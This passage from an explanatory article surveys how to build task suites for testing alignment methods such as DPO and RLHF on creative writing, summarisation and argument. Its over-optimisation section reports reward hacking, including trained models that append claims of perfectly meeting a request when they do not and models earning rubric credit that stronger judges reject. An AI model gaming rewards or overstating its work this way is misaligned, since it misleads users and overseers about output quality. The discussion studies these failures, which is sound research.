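# Task suites for testing alignment methods on creative writing, summarisation and argument

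## Alignment methods and the problem of open-ended text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Initial training on a very large body of text enables it to continue almost any passage but does little to make its answers helpful, accurate or brief. An alignment method is a further procedure that moves the model's outputs towards what people have said or shown they prefer, either during training or when the model generates text. Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses the next action, which here is the next piece of text.

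Alignment methods are easy to test on tasks with right answers, such as arithmetic. Stories, summaries and arguments have no single right answer, so researchers can instead test a method with a task suite, which is a set of writing tasks with their prompts, scoring rules and baselines. The reasons for using several tasks come from how the methods work and how they tend to fail.

### Learning from examples and from preferences

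Most methods start with supervised fine-tuning. People write or collect good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. Good answers of this kind, called demonstrations, are expensive because most people can say which of two short stories they like better, but far fewer can write a good one.

The next stage therefore uses preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a person picks one. The procedure assumes that a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ lies behind such choices, and it connects score and choice through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

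$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the hidden scores of the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward of 7 means little without the reward for another answer to the same prompt. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, a one-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons, and a three-point lead wins about 95%.

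A reward model is a model that learns to estimate this hidden score. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred text, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen text has a clearly higher score and large when the order is wrong. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new texts without a person in the room, which is why anyone builds one.

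Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts those scores to use. The policy writes, the reward model scores, and an optimisation algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring text more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

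The second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. For a model that writes stories, this collapse is at least as serious a danger as inaccurate rewards.

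### Direct preference optimisation and three relatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the RLHF objective but removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

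The best policy is the reference model with high-reward answers scaled up. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and here the Bradley-Terry model helps, since it uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except preference pairs and two models' probabilities:

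$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the other, giving most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Without that weighting, the model can degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

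Three more methods come up often enough to need defining. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for one prompt and credits each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean})/\mathrm{std}$. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a reasoning model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. A rubric reward comes from a language model that judges each output against a written list of criteria. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, the reward is the points earned divided by the points available.

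### Over-optimisation

All of these methods optimise a stand-in for human judgement. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here, the result is over-optimisation, where beyond some point the training score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the public. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and on these they trained smaller proxy reward models, the smallest with 3 million parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

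$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method (this $\beta$ is not the price in the RLHF objective). The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

The evidence for the drift penalty as a remedy is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. How far a policy can safely drift also depends on how much human comparison data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this and test it with a 70-billion-parameter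 gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more drift does not improve quality and may reduce it. More data helps slowly, since going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

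Methods that do without a separate reward model are also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve above also fits DPO and similar methods when the gold score is replaced by a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 judges a system's output better than a baseline's. Models with less capacity, or a tighter limit on drift, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the objective did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

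Over-optimisation is harder to notice in writing than in mathematics. A program can check a mathematical answer against a key, so the training score closely matches what people want. Guo and colleagues used rules like this for mathematics, code and logic, and did not use learned reward models there because they had seen policies exploit them. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward model is hard to build. They used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps of the 1,700-step last stage of training, because longer exposure risked the same exploitation. Checkable tasks can be exploited too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how exploitation can grow when a fixed pass-or-fail checker accepts some wrong answers. However, a person can find such errors by working the problem.

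A story has no correct answer to check against. Another learned model can judge its quality cheaply but makes errors of its own, so dependable judgements require a large number of human readers. Signs of reward hacking also tend to look like strengths. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on human preferences that append long explanations of how perfectly a piece meets the user's request, even when it does not. A reward model may well score these explanations as diligence. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports that reward hacking can set in within a few hundred steps of training on stories.

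Rubrics break "quality" into items that a judge can check one at a time, but a model trained on them can still learn to earn credit that stronger judges would reject. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. One model graded answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers afterwards. Every 25 training steps, the study measured the share of newly credited rubric items that all three panel models rejected. With a weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions while the training score kept rising. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

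Even with the stronger grader, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who did not see it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. All the judges were language models and none of the texts was fiction, so the numbers do not apply to stories. Training on a rubric would probably have a similar effect on stories, though, because a rubric for a story will also leave things out.

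### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended when many outputs are acceptable, no answer key exists, and competent readers disagree about which output is best. Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered people's short English queries to GPT-4 and used a language model to sort them by whether they allow one valid answer or several. About three quarters (26,070) allowed several, and 58% of those asked for creative content.

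The same researchers collected 25 independent human judgements for each item in a sample of answers, whereas preference datasets often have about three. Readers often disagreed, and on some pairs they split almost evenly across the options. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely on the items they disagreed on. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports low agreement even among well-intentioned annotators with clear guidelines, whether the models they compared were close in ability or far apart. Low agreement therefore cannot be used to identify careless labelling, since honest differences of taste also produce it.

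This matters for the formulas above, which assume one hidden score per text. Suppose 13 of 25 readers prefer one ending of a story and 12 prefer another. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the two endings a gap of $\log(13/12)$, about 0.08, which is close to a tie. The gap is the same whether all 25 readers found the endings nearly equal or two camps felt strongly in opposite directions. Training on such labels optimises a policy for an average preference that may not match any actual reader's.

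Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum of open-endedness that runs from mathematics and code, through questions with less structured answers, to creative writing. Summaries, arguments and stories fall at different points on it. A summary can be written well in many ways, but anyone with the source can check whether a sentence is faithful to it. An argument can take either side and support it in many ways, but a reader can tell whether a reason bears on the claim. A story has the fewest fixed requirements to check.

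### One library, three tasks

To illustrate the differences, suppose a town council plans to close the public library and has published a report giving its reasons. A model receives three prompts: write a short story about the closure, summarise the report, and argue for or against the plan.

| Task | What a good answer needs | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Invented people and events, a particular voice, some development the reader did not see coming | A plot and phrasing that the model would produce for any closing building |
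| Summary | The report's main points in little space, and nothing the report does not support | Padding, a missing main reason, an invented detail |
| Argument | A clear claim, reasons in an order that supports it, a reply to the best objection | A list of unconnected points, or feeling in place of reasons |

Invention is essential to a story but a fault in a summary. Suppose a team uses DPO to train a policy on pairs of stories, labelled by readers who happen to like long, vivid ones. The policy's win rate on stories goes up. When asked to summarise a council report, the same policy may write twice as much as is useful and add a tearful librarian who isn't in the source. Its arguments might improve, because a vivid example can support a claim, or they might get worse because it uses vivid examples in place of reasons. The win rate on stories doesn't measure these effects on summaries and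 arguments.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a single score hides such differences. It compares several alignment methods on one 7-billion-parameter model and scores five qualities separately. DPO was among the leaders on factual accuracy, while PPO best balanced brevity with offering useful guidance unasked. The tests covered instructions, summaries and safety prompts but had no separate story task. Even so, they raise a similar doubt about the library policy, whose higher win rate may reflect better writing or only one habit that one task happens to reward.

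## How tasks are chosen for a suite

A second task can show whether the library policy writes better or has only picked up a habit, provided that the habit costs something there. Choosing tasks therefore starts with finding ones that reward different things. The other considerations are mostly practical, and they tend to favour whatever tasks earlier researchers have already used. A working list of criteria looks like this:

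| Criterion | What to check |
|---|---|
| Distinct objectives | Does some behaviour that raises the score on one task lower it on another? |
| Prompts and preference data | Are there enough prompts, and preference pairs if the method trains on them? |
| Reliable scoring | Does the scorer agree with careful readers on this task, and not only on a similar one? |
| Room for improvement | How far are the best systems from the top of the scale? |
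| Power to separate | Do better and worse systems get scores that differ by more than chance? |
| Freedom from leakage | Did the model, or the scorer, meet the test material in training? |
| Resemblance to real use | Do people ask for texts like these, with inputs like these? |
| Cost | What does one full run of writing and judging cost? |

### Sorting tasks by what happens to information

Two tasks can look different and still reward the same thing. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares tasks by how information changes between input and output. Compression tasks, such as summarisation, keep only the most important part of the input. Transduction tasks, such as translation, change the wording but keep all the content. Creation tasks, such as dialogue and story generation, add content that was not in the input.

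They build their measures for all three on one quantity, which they call information alignment. It has nothing to do with alignment methods, so "information overlap score" is a safer name. Take a text $a$ of $N$ tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) and another text $b$:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(a \to b) = \langle \alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots, \alpha_N \rangle, \qquad \alpha_n \in [0,1]$$

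Each $\alpha_n$ is the confidence that $b$ supports the information in the $n$-th token of $a$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ can change the result, since the council report may support every word of a one-line summary, while the summary supports very little of the report.

A language model has to estimate these confidences. In one version, Deng and colleagues blank out parts of a real output and have a second model fill the gaps without seeing the source. They then train a third model to distinguish the original words from the filled-in ones, which the source presumably does not support. A simpler version compares each token's numerical representation with its closest match in the other text.

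For a source $x$, a summary $y$ and a human-written reference summary $r$, the two measures for compression are

$$\mathrm{Consistency}(y,x) = \mathrm{mean}\big(\mathrm{overlap}(y \to x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Relevance}(y,x,r) = \mathrm{mean}\big(\mathrm{overlap}(r \to y)\big) \times \mathrm{mean}\big(\mathrm{overlap}(y \to x)\big)$$

Consistency measures a summary's faithfulness. Relevance has two factors. The first estimates how much of the reference summary's content the new summary covers, and the second is consistency, so a summary that covers the main points but invents others loses marks. Both factors need to be means, because with a maximum a single well-supported word could earn a summary full marks. For transduction, the measure is a harmonic mean of the overlap in both directions, which penalises a rewrite for omissions as well as additions.

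Creation tasks use a sum. In their example, a chatbot writes a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ with some background knowledge $c$, such as an encyclopedia article:

$$\mathrm{Engagingness}(y,x,c) = \mathrm{sum}\big(\mathrm{overlap}(y \to [x,c])\big)$$

Here $[x,c]$ is the conversation joined to the background text. A companion measure, groundedness, sums the overlap with $c$ alone. The argument for summing is that a creation task allows new information, so the total amount matters more than the density.

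Summing and averaging token overlap can rank the same two summaries differently. Suppose a 50-token summary of the council report has an average overlap of 0.9 with its source, and a policy adds 50 tokens of vaguer material with an average overlap of 0.5. The mean drops from 0.9 to 0.7, but the sum rises from 45 to 70. If the existing scores stay the same, adding text can never lower the sum, because no token's overlap $\alpha_n$ is negative, but it lowers the mean whenever the new tokens have a lower average overlap than the old ones.

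Averaging therefore suits summaries better, though it doesn't reward brevity. A "summary" that copies the whole report has perfect consistency, and it has near-perfect relevance because the report contains nearly everything a human summary would mention. A suite that uses these formulas also needs a word limit or a separate measure of information density.

The sum has a different weakness on stories, where the prompt is often only a sentence. If the policy invented a librarian, she would earn little credit because nothing in the prompt supports her, but repeating the prompt would earn a lot. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the measures matched human ratings about as well as the best existing ones or better, but the creation task was dialogue with facts supplied. The scheme is more useful for deciding which tasks differ than for scoring fiction.

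The place of argument has to be inferred from the definitions of creation and compression. An essay on a one-line motion looks like creation, since the writer has to supply the reasons. An essay that argues from a council report is partly compression, because the writer must select points from the report and state them faithfully. Neither formula measures whether the reasons support the claim, and shuffling an essay's paragraphs might hardly change its score.

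### A method that only makes texts longer

Suppose an alignment method just makes outputs 50% longer. The judge likes the extra scene in the stories and the extra example in the essays, but the summaries gain only padding. Invented but plausible win rates against the original model are 58% on stories, 56% on essays and 41% on summaries. A suite containing just the first two tasks would suggest that the method improves writing in general. The average over all three is about 52%, which looks like no effect, so the contrast is useful only if the suite reports each task separately.

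The signs in this example are assumptions, and there is evidence against them. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared length with quality scores for Chinese texts by ten language models. Longer outputs scored higher when the model filled gaps in an existing text (a correlation of 0.38), but slightly lower when it expanded an outline (−0.18) or wrote freely on a topic (−0.12). These weak correlations are across different prompts and models, so they don't show how lengthening a particular text would affect its score. They are still a reason to check, which a designer can do by having one baseline model answer the same prompts at two lengths and seeing which way each score moves.

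Alternatively, the prompt can fix the length. Ye and Benton ask for a 1,000-word story on a given topic, so a policy gains little by writing more. However, the story task can then no longer be used to detect a preference for length, so the suite needs another task that can.

### The tasks that alignment papers inherited

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO tested it on three tasks with existing data. The first was to continue the opening of an IMDb film review so that the result was positive. An existing sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given drift from the reference model. The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using preference pairs that people had labelled for earlier work. The third was single-turn dialogue, using 170,000 conversations that each ended in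 a labelled pair of replies. The researchers seem to have chosen these tasks more for their available data and easy scoring than to cover different kinds of writing.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks for reinforcement learning on text. The tasks are continuing film reviews, writing a sentence that uses given concepts, summarising news, describing tables, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and small talk.

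GRUE gives each task its own mix of measures to make reward hacking on any one measure harder. Some measure success at the task, such as the sentiment of a review or a summary's overlap with a human-written one, and others measure whether the text reads naturally. Both kinds are necessary because training on the review task without a drift penalty easily reached high sentiment scores but made the text less natural. Ramamurthy and colleagues also report that a 220-million-parameter model trained with supervision and their own reinforcement learning algorithm outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model trained with supervision alone.

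GRUE covers compression, transduction and some creation under Deng's scheme, but it has no story-writing or argument task. Its stories appear only as reading material for the questions. Many of its measures compare an output with a reference text, which makes sense for a translation but would penalise a good story for having a different plot.

Two of the three tasks in the DPO paper, IMDb reviews and Reddit summaries, were still in use in 2025. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both to test its method, but its third task is instruction following instead of dialogue. The method steers a large model while it writes, without changing its parameters. The large model proposes continuations, and the method favours those to which a small aligned model assigns a higher probability than its unaligned counterpart does.

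Reusing tasks makes results easier to compare, and even this narrow suite revealed real differences. The best setting depended on the task. Steering one token at a time generally worked best on sentiment, while slightly longer steps worked better on summaries. On instruction following, an older search method beat W2S-AlignTree on two of the eight large models, according to both reward models used for scoring.

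Sentiment is the weakest of these tasks as a test of writing. It can be scored reliably, but few people ask a model to finish a film review positively, and a policy can succeed by adding praise. The inherited suites are also of little use for studying the library problem, because the DPO experiments trained a separate policy for each task. Ding and colleagues likewise tuned one small guide on sentiment and another on summaries. This design tests whether a method works on several tasks, but not whether training on stories damages summaries, which requires testing the same policy on both.

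### Suites built for coverage

Some newer benchmarks first categorise the kinds of writing people do, then look for prompts in each category. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides writing into six domains: academic and engineering, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising and marketing. These domains contain 100 subdomains and 1,239 prompts.

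Two language models drafted the prompts, and further steps added requirements such as a tone, a template or a word count. Thirty annotators then collected source material, and five experts removed irrelevant text and revised unrealistic requests. The resulting inputs average 1,546 tokens, much longer than a typical story prompt, and the longest is 19,361. A language model writes five scoring criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model trained as a critic scores responses from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

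Covering many subjects doesn't guarantee that the tasks test different skills. The top model in Wu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1, scored between 8.5 and 8.7 in all six domains, so for that model five of the six scores added almost no information. Weaker models' scores varied more across domains. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 7.8 on education and 6.9 on literature and art.

Feng and colleagues vary the amount of help the model gets as well as the genre. HoWToBench has 1,302 Chinese writing prompts in three formats. In completion tasks, the model fills in missing paragraphs. In guided tasks, it expands an outline, and in open tasks it gets little more than a genre, a topic, a one-sentence summary and a target length. GPT-4o had the highest completion score of the ten models, 6.60 out of 10, but its score fell by 15% on guided tasks and 18.8% on open ones, and it ranked fourth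 on both. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on all three formats, with 6.10, 6.15 and 6.06.

A suite of only completion tasks would have put the wrong model first for open writing. The size of GPT-4o's drop is harder to interpret, because the completion tasks also cover only creative genres and have no score for format, whereas the other two task formats include contracts, reports and plans and do score format.

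A third approach is to combine existing benchmarks that have different strengths. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) tests an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepWriter, on LongBench-Write for very long texts, HelloBench for requests from real users, and WritingBench for specialised writing with detailed constraints. To train the model, Wang, Que and colleagues took good finished texts, searched for plans that could have led to each one and made it more probable, and fine-tuned on the results.

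Whether DeepWriter beat GPT-4o depended on the benchmark. It won on LongBench-Write, 91.3 to 83.1, and was almost level on HelloBench's story-continuation subset. It lost in every WritingBench domain, by more than seven points in literature and art.

The combination also helped show which parts of the method mattered. Wang and colleagues trained one version without phrases expressing hesitation or second thoughts in its plans. Its academic score on WritingBench hardly changed (72.2 to 71.7), but its literature and art score fell from 70.6 to 62.0. If the suite had included only academic tasks, those phrases would have seemed unnecessary.

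### Room to improve and power to separate

A task is no use for comparing methods once every good system scores near the maximum. On WritingBench, the top four systems scored between 8.37 and 8.55 out of 10. HoWToBench seems to leave more room for improvement, with averages from 4.59 to 6.10, although its judges may mark more harshly. Both sets of results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer systems probably have less room left.

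The scorer affects how far apart models score as much as the prompts do. With the original WritingBench critic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than half a point behind ChatGPT-4o on a ten-point scale. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's later scoring procedure with another judge, and Claude 3.5 averaged about 15 points behind GPT-4o on what appears to be a hundred-point scale. The model versions may differ, but most of the change probably comes from the scoring. Results from the two procedures aren't comparable, so developers have to rerun a suite's baselines whenever its scorer changes.

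Some genres also separate systems better than others. In Feng and colleagues' results, the best model led the second by 0.71 points on fiction and by 0.20 on letters. The gap between best and worst was about twice as wide on fiction as on letters. Letters are a common request and worth testing, but they would need many more prompts to show the same difference in quality.

The number of prompts sets a limit of its own. If two systems are equally good and there are no ties, the standard error of a win rate over $n$ independent prompts is

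$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 55% could easily be luck. With 400 prompts, it is 2.5 points, and 55% starts to look like a real difference. WritingBench's literature and art domain has 242 prompts, for a standard error of about 3.2 points. LongBench-Write has only 120, for about 4.6. Even a large benchmark can have too few prompts for the one kind of writing that a method was meant to improve.

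### Data, scoring, leakage and cost

Preference data is plentiful but uneven across kinds of writing. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to classify the examples in widely used open DPO datasets. In the four general datasets, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the examples. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning generally made up 2% to 6% each. If a team trains on these datasets and tests on stories, most of what the policy learns will come from preferences about other tasks.

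The labels are also noisy. In the same four datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common and harm training. Some of the disagreement must come from the reward model's mistakes, and some may reflect differences in taste on open-ended requests.

A scorer needs to be checked on each task it will be used for. When Feng and colleagues ranked systems by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, the correlation with human ratings was 0.87 on completion tasks but 0.06 on guided ones. Someone who had validated ROUGE-L only on completion tasks would have wrongly trusted it on guided ones.

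Test texts can leak into a model's training data. Feng and colleagues took human writing from public websites and derived prompts that could have produced it, so a model trained on one of those pages could fill in the missing paragraphs partly from memory. The references that judges use for comparison are also a problem. Experts preferred a language model's version to the human original for 137 of the 1,302 prompts, and the preferred version became the reference. Those 137 model-written references came from GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which the benchmark also tests.

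A suite's scorer can influence the training of the models it later scores. Wu and colleagues used their critic to select the better half of 24,000 training examples, then fine-tuned two small models on that half. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rose from 6.35 to 8.49 on WritingBench, level with the best systems, but the same critic gave those scores. Some of the gain may be real improvement and some may come from matching the critic's particular biases, and the two can't be separated using its scores alone. The fine-tuned models are also two of the top four that seemed so close together.

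Shared origins between a benchmark and training data are a milder warning sign. The project that created LongBench-Write also released a training set, and Wang and colleagues used some of it to train DeepWriter. That might have contributed to DeepWriter's unexpectedly high score on LongBench-Write, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the project's own 8-billion-parameter model scored only 76.5.

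More realistic tasks tend to cost more. HelloBench draws on real requests, which vary widely and are harder to score consistently. A fixed template is cheaper and more uniform but covers only one situation. Human judgement is the largest expense. To check their scoring method, Feng and colleagues collected 3,978 ratings from 36 experts, with two scores for each of nine outputs on 221 prompts. Their automatic method cost $7.34 and had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores, while a single pass with a detailed rubric cost $1.31 and had a correlation of 0.89. That difference in correlation is small when ranking only nine systems. A team that tests many versions of a policy during training may do better to use the cheaper scorer with more prompts.

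### Stories, summaries and arguments in one suite

None of the alignment papers discussed so far tests a method on all three of stories, summaries and arguments and reports a separate score for each. The closest match outside alignment is *Context-Tuning* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which uses three story datasets and one dataset of arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate controversial views. It includes no summaries, and its method trains a model to reproduce existing texts using input-specific prompts, without using preferences.

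| Work | Stories | Summaries | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO paper, 2023 | No, film reviews only | Yes | No |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | No, film reviews only | Yes | No |
| Ding and colleagues | No, film reviews only | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | A listed genre without its own score | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No separate score | No separate score |

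HoWToBench comes closest in coverage, but it compares finished models rather than testing an alignment method. A suite can also include argument data without testing argument. For example, Tang and colleagues illustrate an ordinary fixed prompt by pairing a ChangeMyView title with an instruction to write a story about it.

These few works show that testing an alignment method on creative writing, summarisation and argument together is not the default. They are a small part of a large literature, so a paper that does this may well exist. A team that wants all three tasks would probably have to combine datasets that others built for separate purposes, and check each one against the criteria again.

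## Creative writing as a test task

A scorer has less to check in a story than in a summary or an argument, so results depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. They have to choose the premise, the length of the story, how many stories the model writes from each premise, and whether to compare them with stories written by people.

### Setting up the task

A common source of premises is WritingPrompts, a dataset that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin introduced in 2018. It comes from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used a version that includes readers' upvotes, with 421,330 premise-story pairs for training and 45,868 for testing. A premise can have several human stories, so the dataset shows how differently people treat the same idea.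 The upvotes are only a rough guide to quality, because a decent story gets few votes if few people see it.

A premise can be much shorter or much longer than a Reddit post. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the model only a title. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had the model continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next events. An outline makes it easier to judge whether the model followed instructions, but it settles most of the plot. If the library prompt already specifies that the librarian hides the keys and the council backs down, the model can still show skill in dialogue and pacing but has little left to invent.

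The length limit affects diversity scores as well as quality scores, because longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers some measures of variety. But very short stories leave little room for a plot to develop, and Lanchantin and colleagues' longest stories were one paragraph.

One story per premise is enough to estimate quality, but measuring variety requires several stories per premise. Chung and colleagues sampled four stories for each of 1,000 test premises, and Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 16 for each title.

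EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 is a much smaller benchmark. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, it has 32 fixed prompts and runs each three times, producing 96 texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marks each text against a rubric and then compares texts in pairs. Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive games, turns the results and winning margins into a rating for each model. In May 2025 the EQ-Bench front page listed v3 beside an older version marked as legacy. A suite should record which version and judge it used.

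The three runs make the quality rating steadier, but the scoring doesn't appear to include how much they differ. The sampling settings also make the runs more alike. A temperature of 0.7 favours likely tokens more than the model's unadjusted probabilities (a temperature of 1) would, and a min-p cut-off of 0.1 excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. A team that wants to measure diversity on these prompts should use the same settings for every system.

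With 32 prompts, small differences in quality are hard to detect. Running each prompt three times gives 96 results. If these were independent, a simple win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 5.1 percentage points. If the three runs from each prompt tend to win or lose together, the standard error is closer to 8.8 points, as it would be with 32 independent results.

### Quality, originality and diversity

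"Creative" can mean at least three things here. Quality is how good each story is on its own. Originality is how far a story differs from text that already exists, and diversity is how much a model's own stories differ from one another. Chung and colleagues define quality and diversity for a prompt $x$ and $N$ sampled stories as

$$\mathrm{Quality}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r(x,y_i), \qquad \mathrm{Diversity}(x) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d(y_i,y_j)$$

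where $r$ scores one story and $d$ is the distance between two stories. Each story's average distance from the others is its deviation.

A model can do well on any one of quality, diversity and originality and badly on the other two. If it reproduced five different published stories about libraries, its outputs would be good and varied but not original. If it wrote the same excellent new story five times, they would be original but not diverse. Random words would be highly diverse but worthless, so diversity is useful only among outputs that answer the prompt. Originality needs a separate comparison with existing texts, such as a search for long shared passages. The training studies below concentrate on quality and diversity.

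### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is

$$\mathrm{distinct}_n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average this score for runs of one to five words over ten outputs per prompt. They also report a length-corrected version and SelfBLEU, which measures how many of one output's short word sequences also appear in the others. A lower SelfBLEU means more variety.

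Embedding distance tries to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar texts similar vectors. The cosine distance between vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result depends on which features of a text the embedding model was built to represent. Chung and colleagues use one model for meaning and another for style. The style model estimates whether the same person could have written both texts.

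Functional diversity is the number of outputs that a user would see as meaningfully different. To measure it, readers or a language model sort the outputs for one prompt into groups that serve the same purpose, then count the groups. The evaluation has to specify the purpose before the sorting starts, because a novelist looking for a plot and a teacher looking for vocabulary would sort the same stories differently.

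Suppose a policy writes five stories about the library closure, and someone summarises each in a sentence:

| Story | Plot |
|---|---|
| A librarian finds an old deed that saves the building. | A document saves the library |
| While packing atlases, Tomas uncovers the founder's will, which forbids any sale. | A document saves the library |
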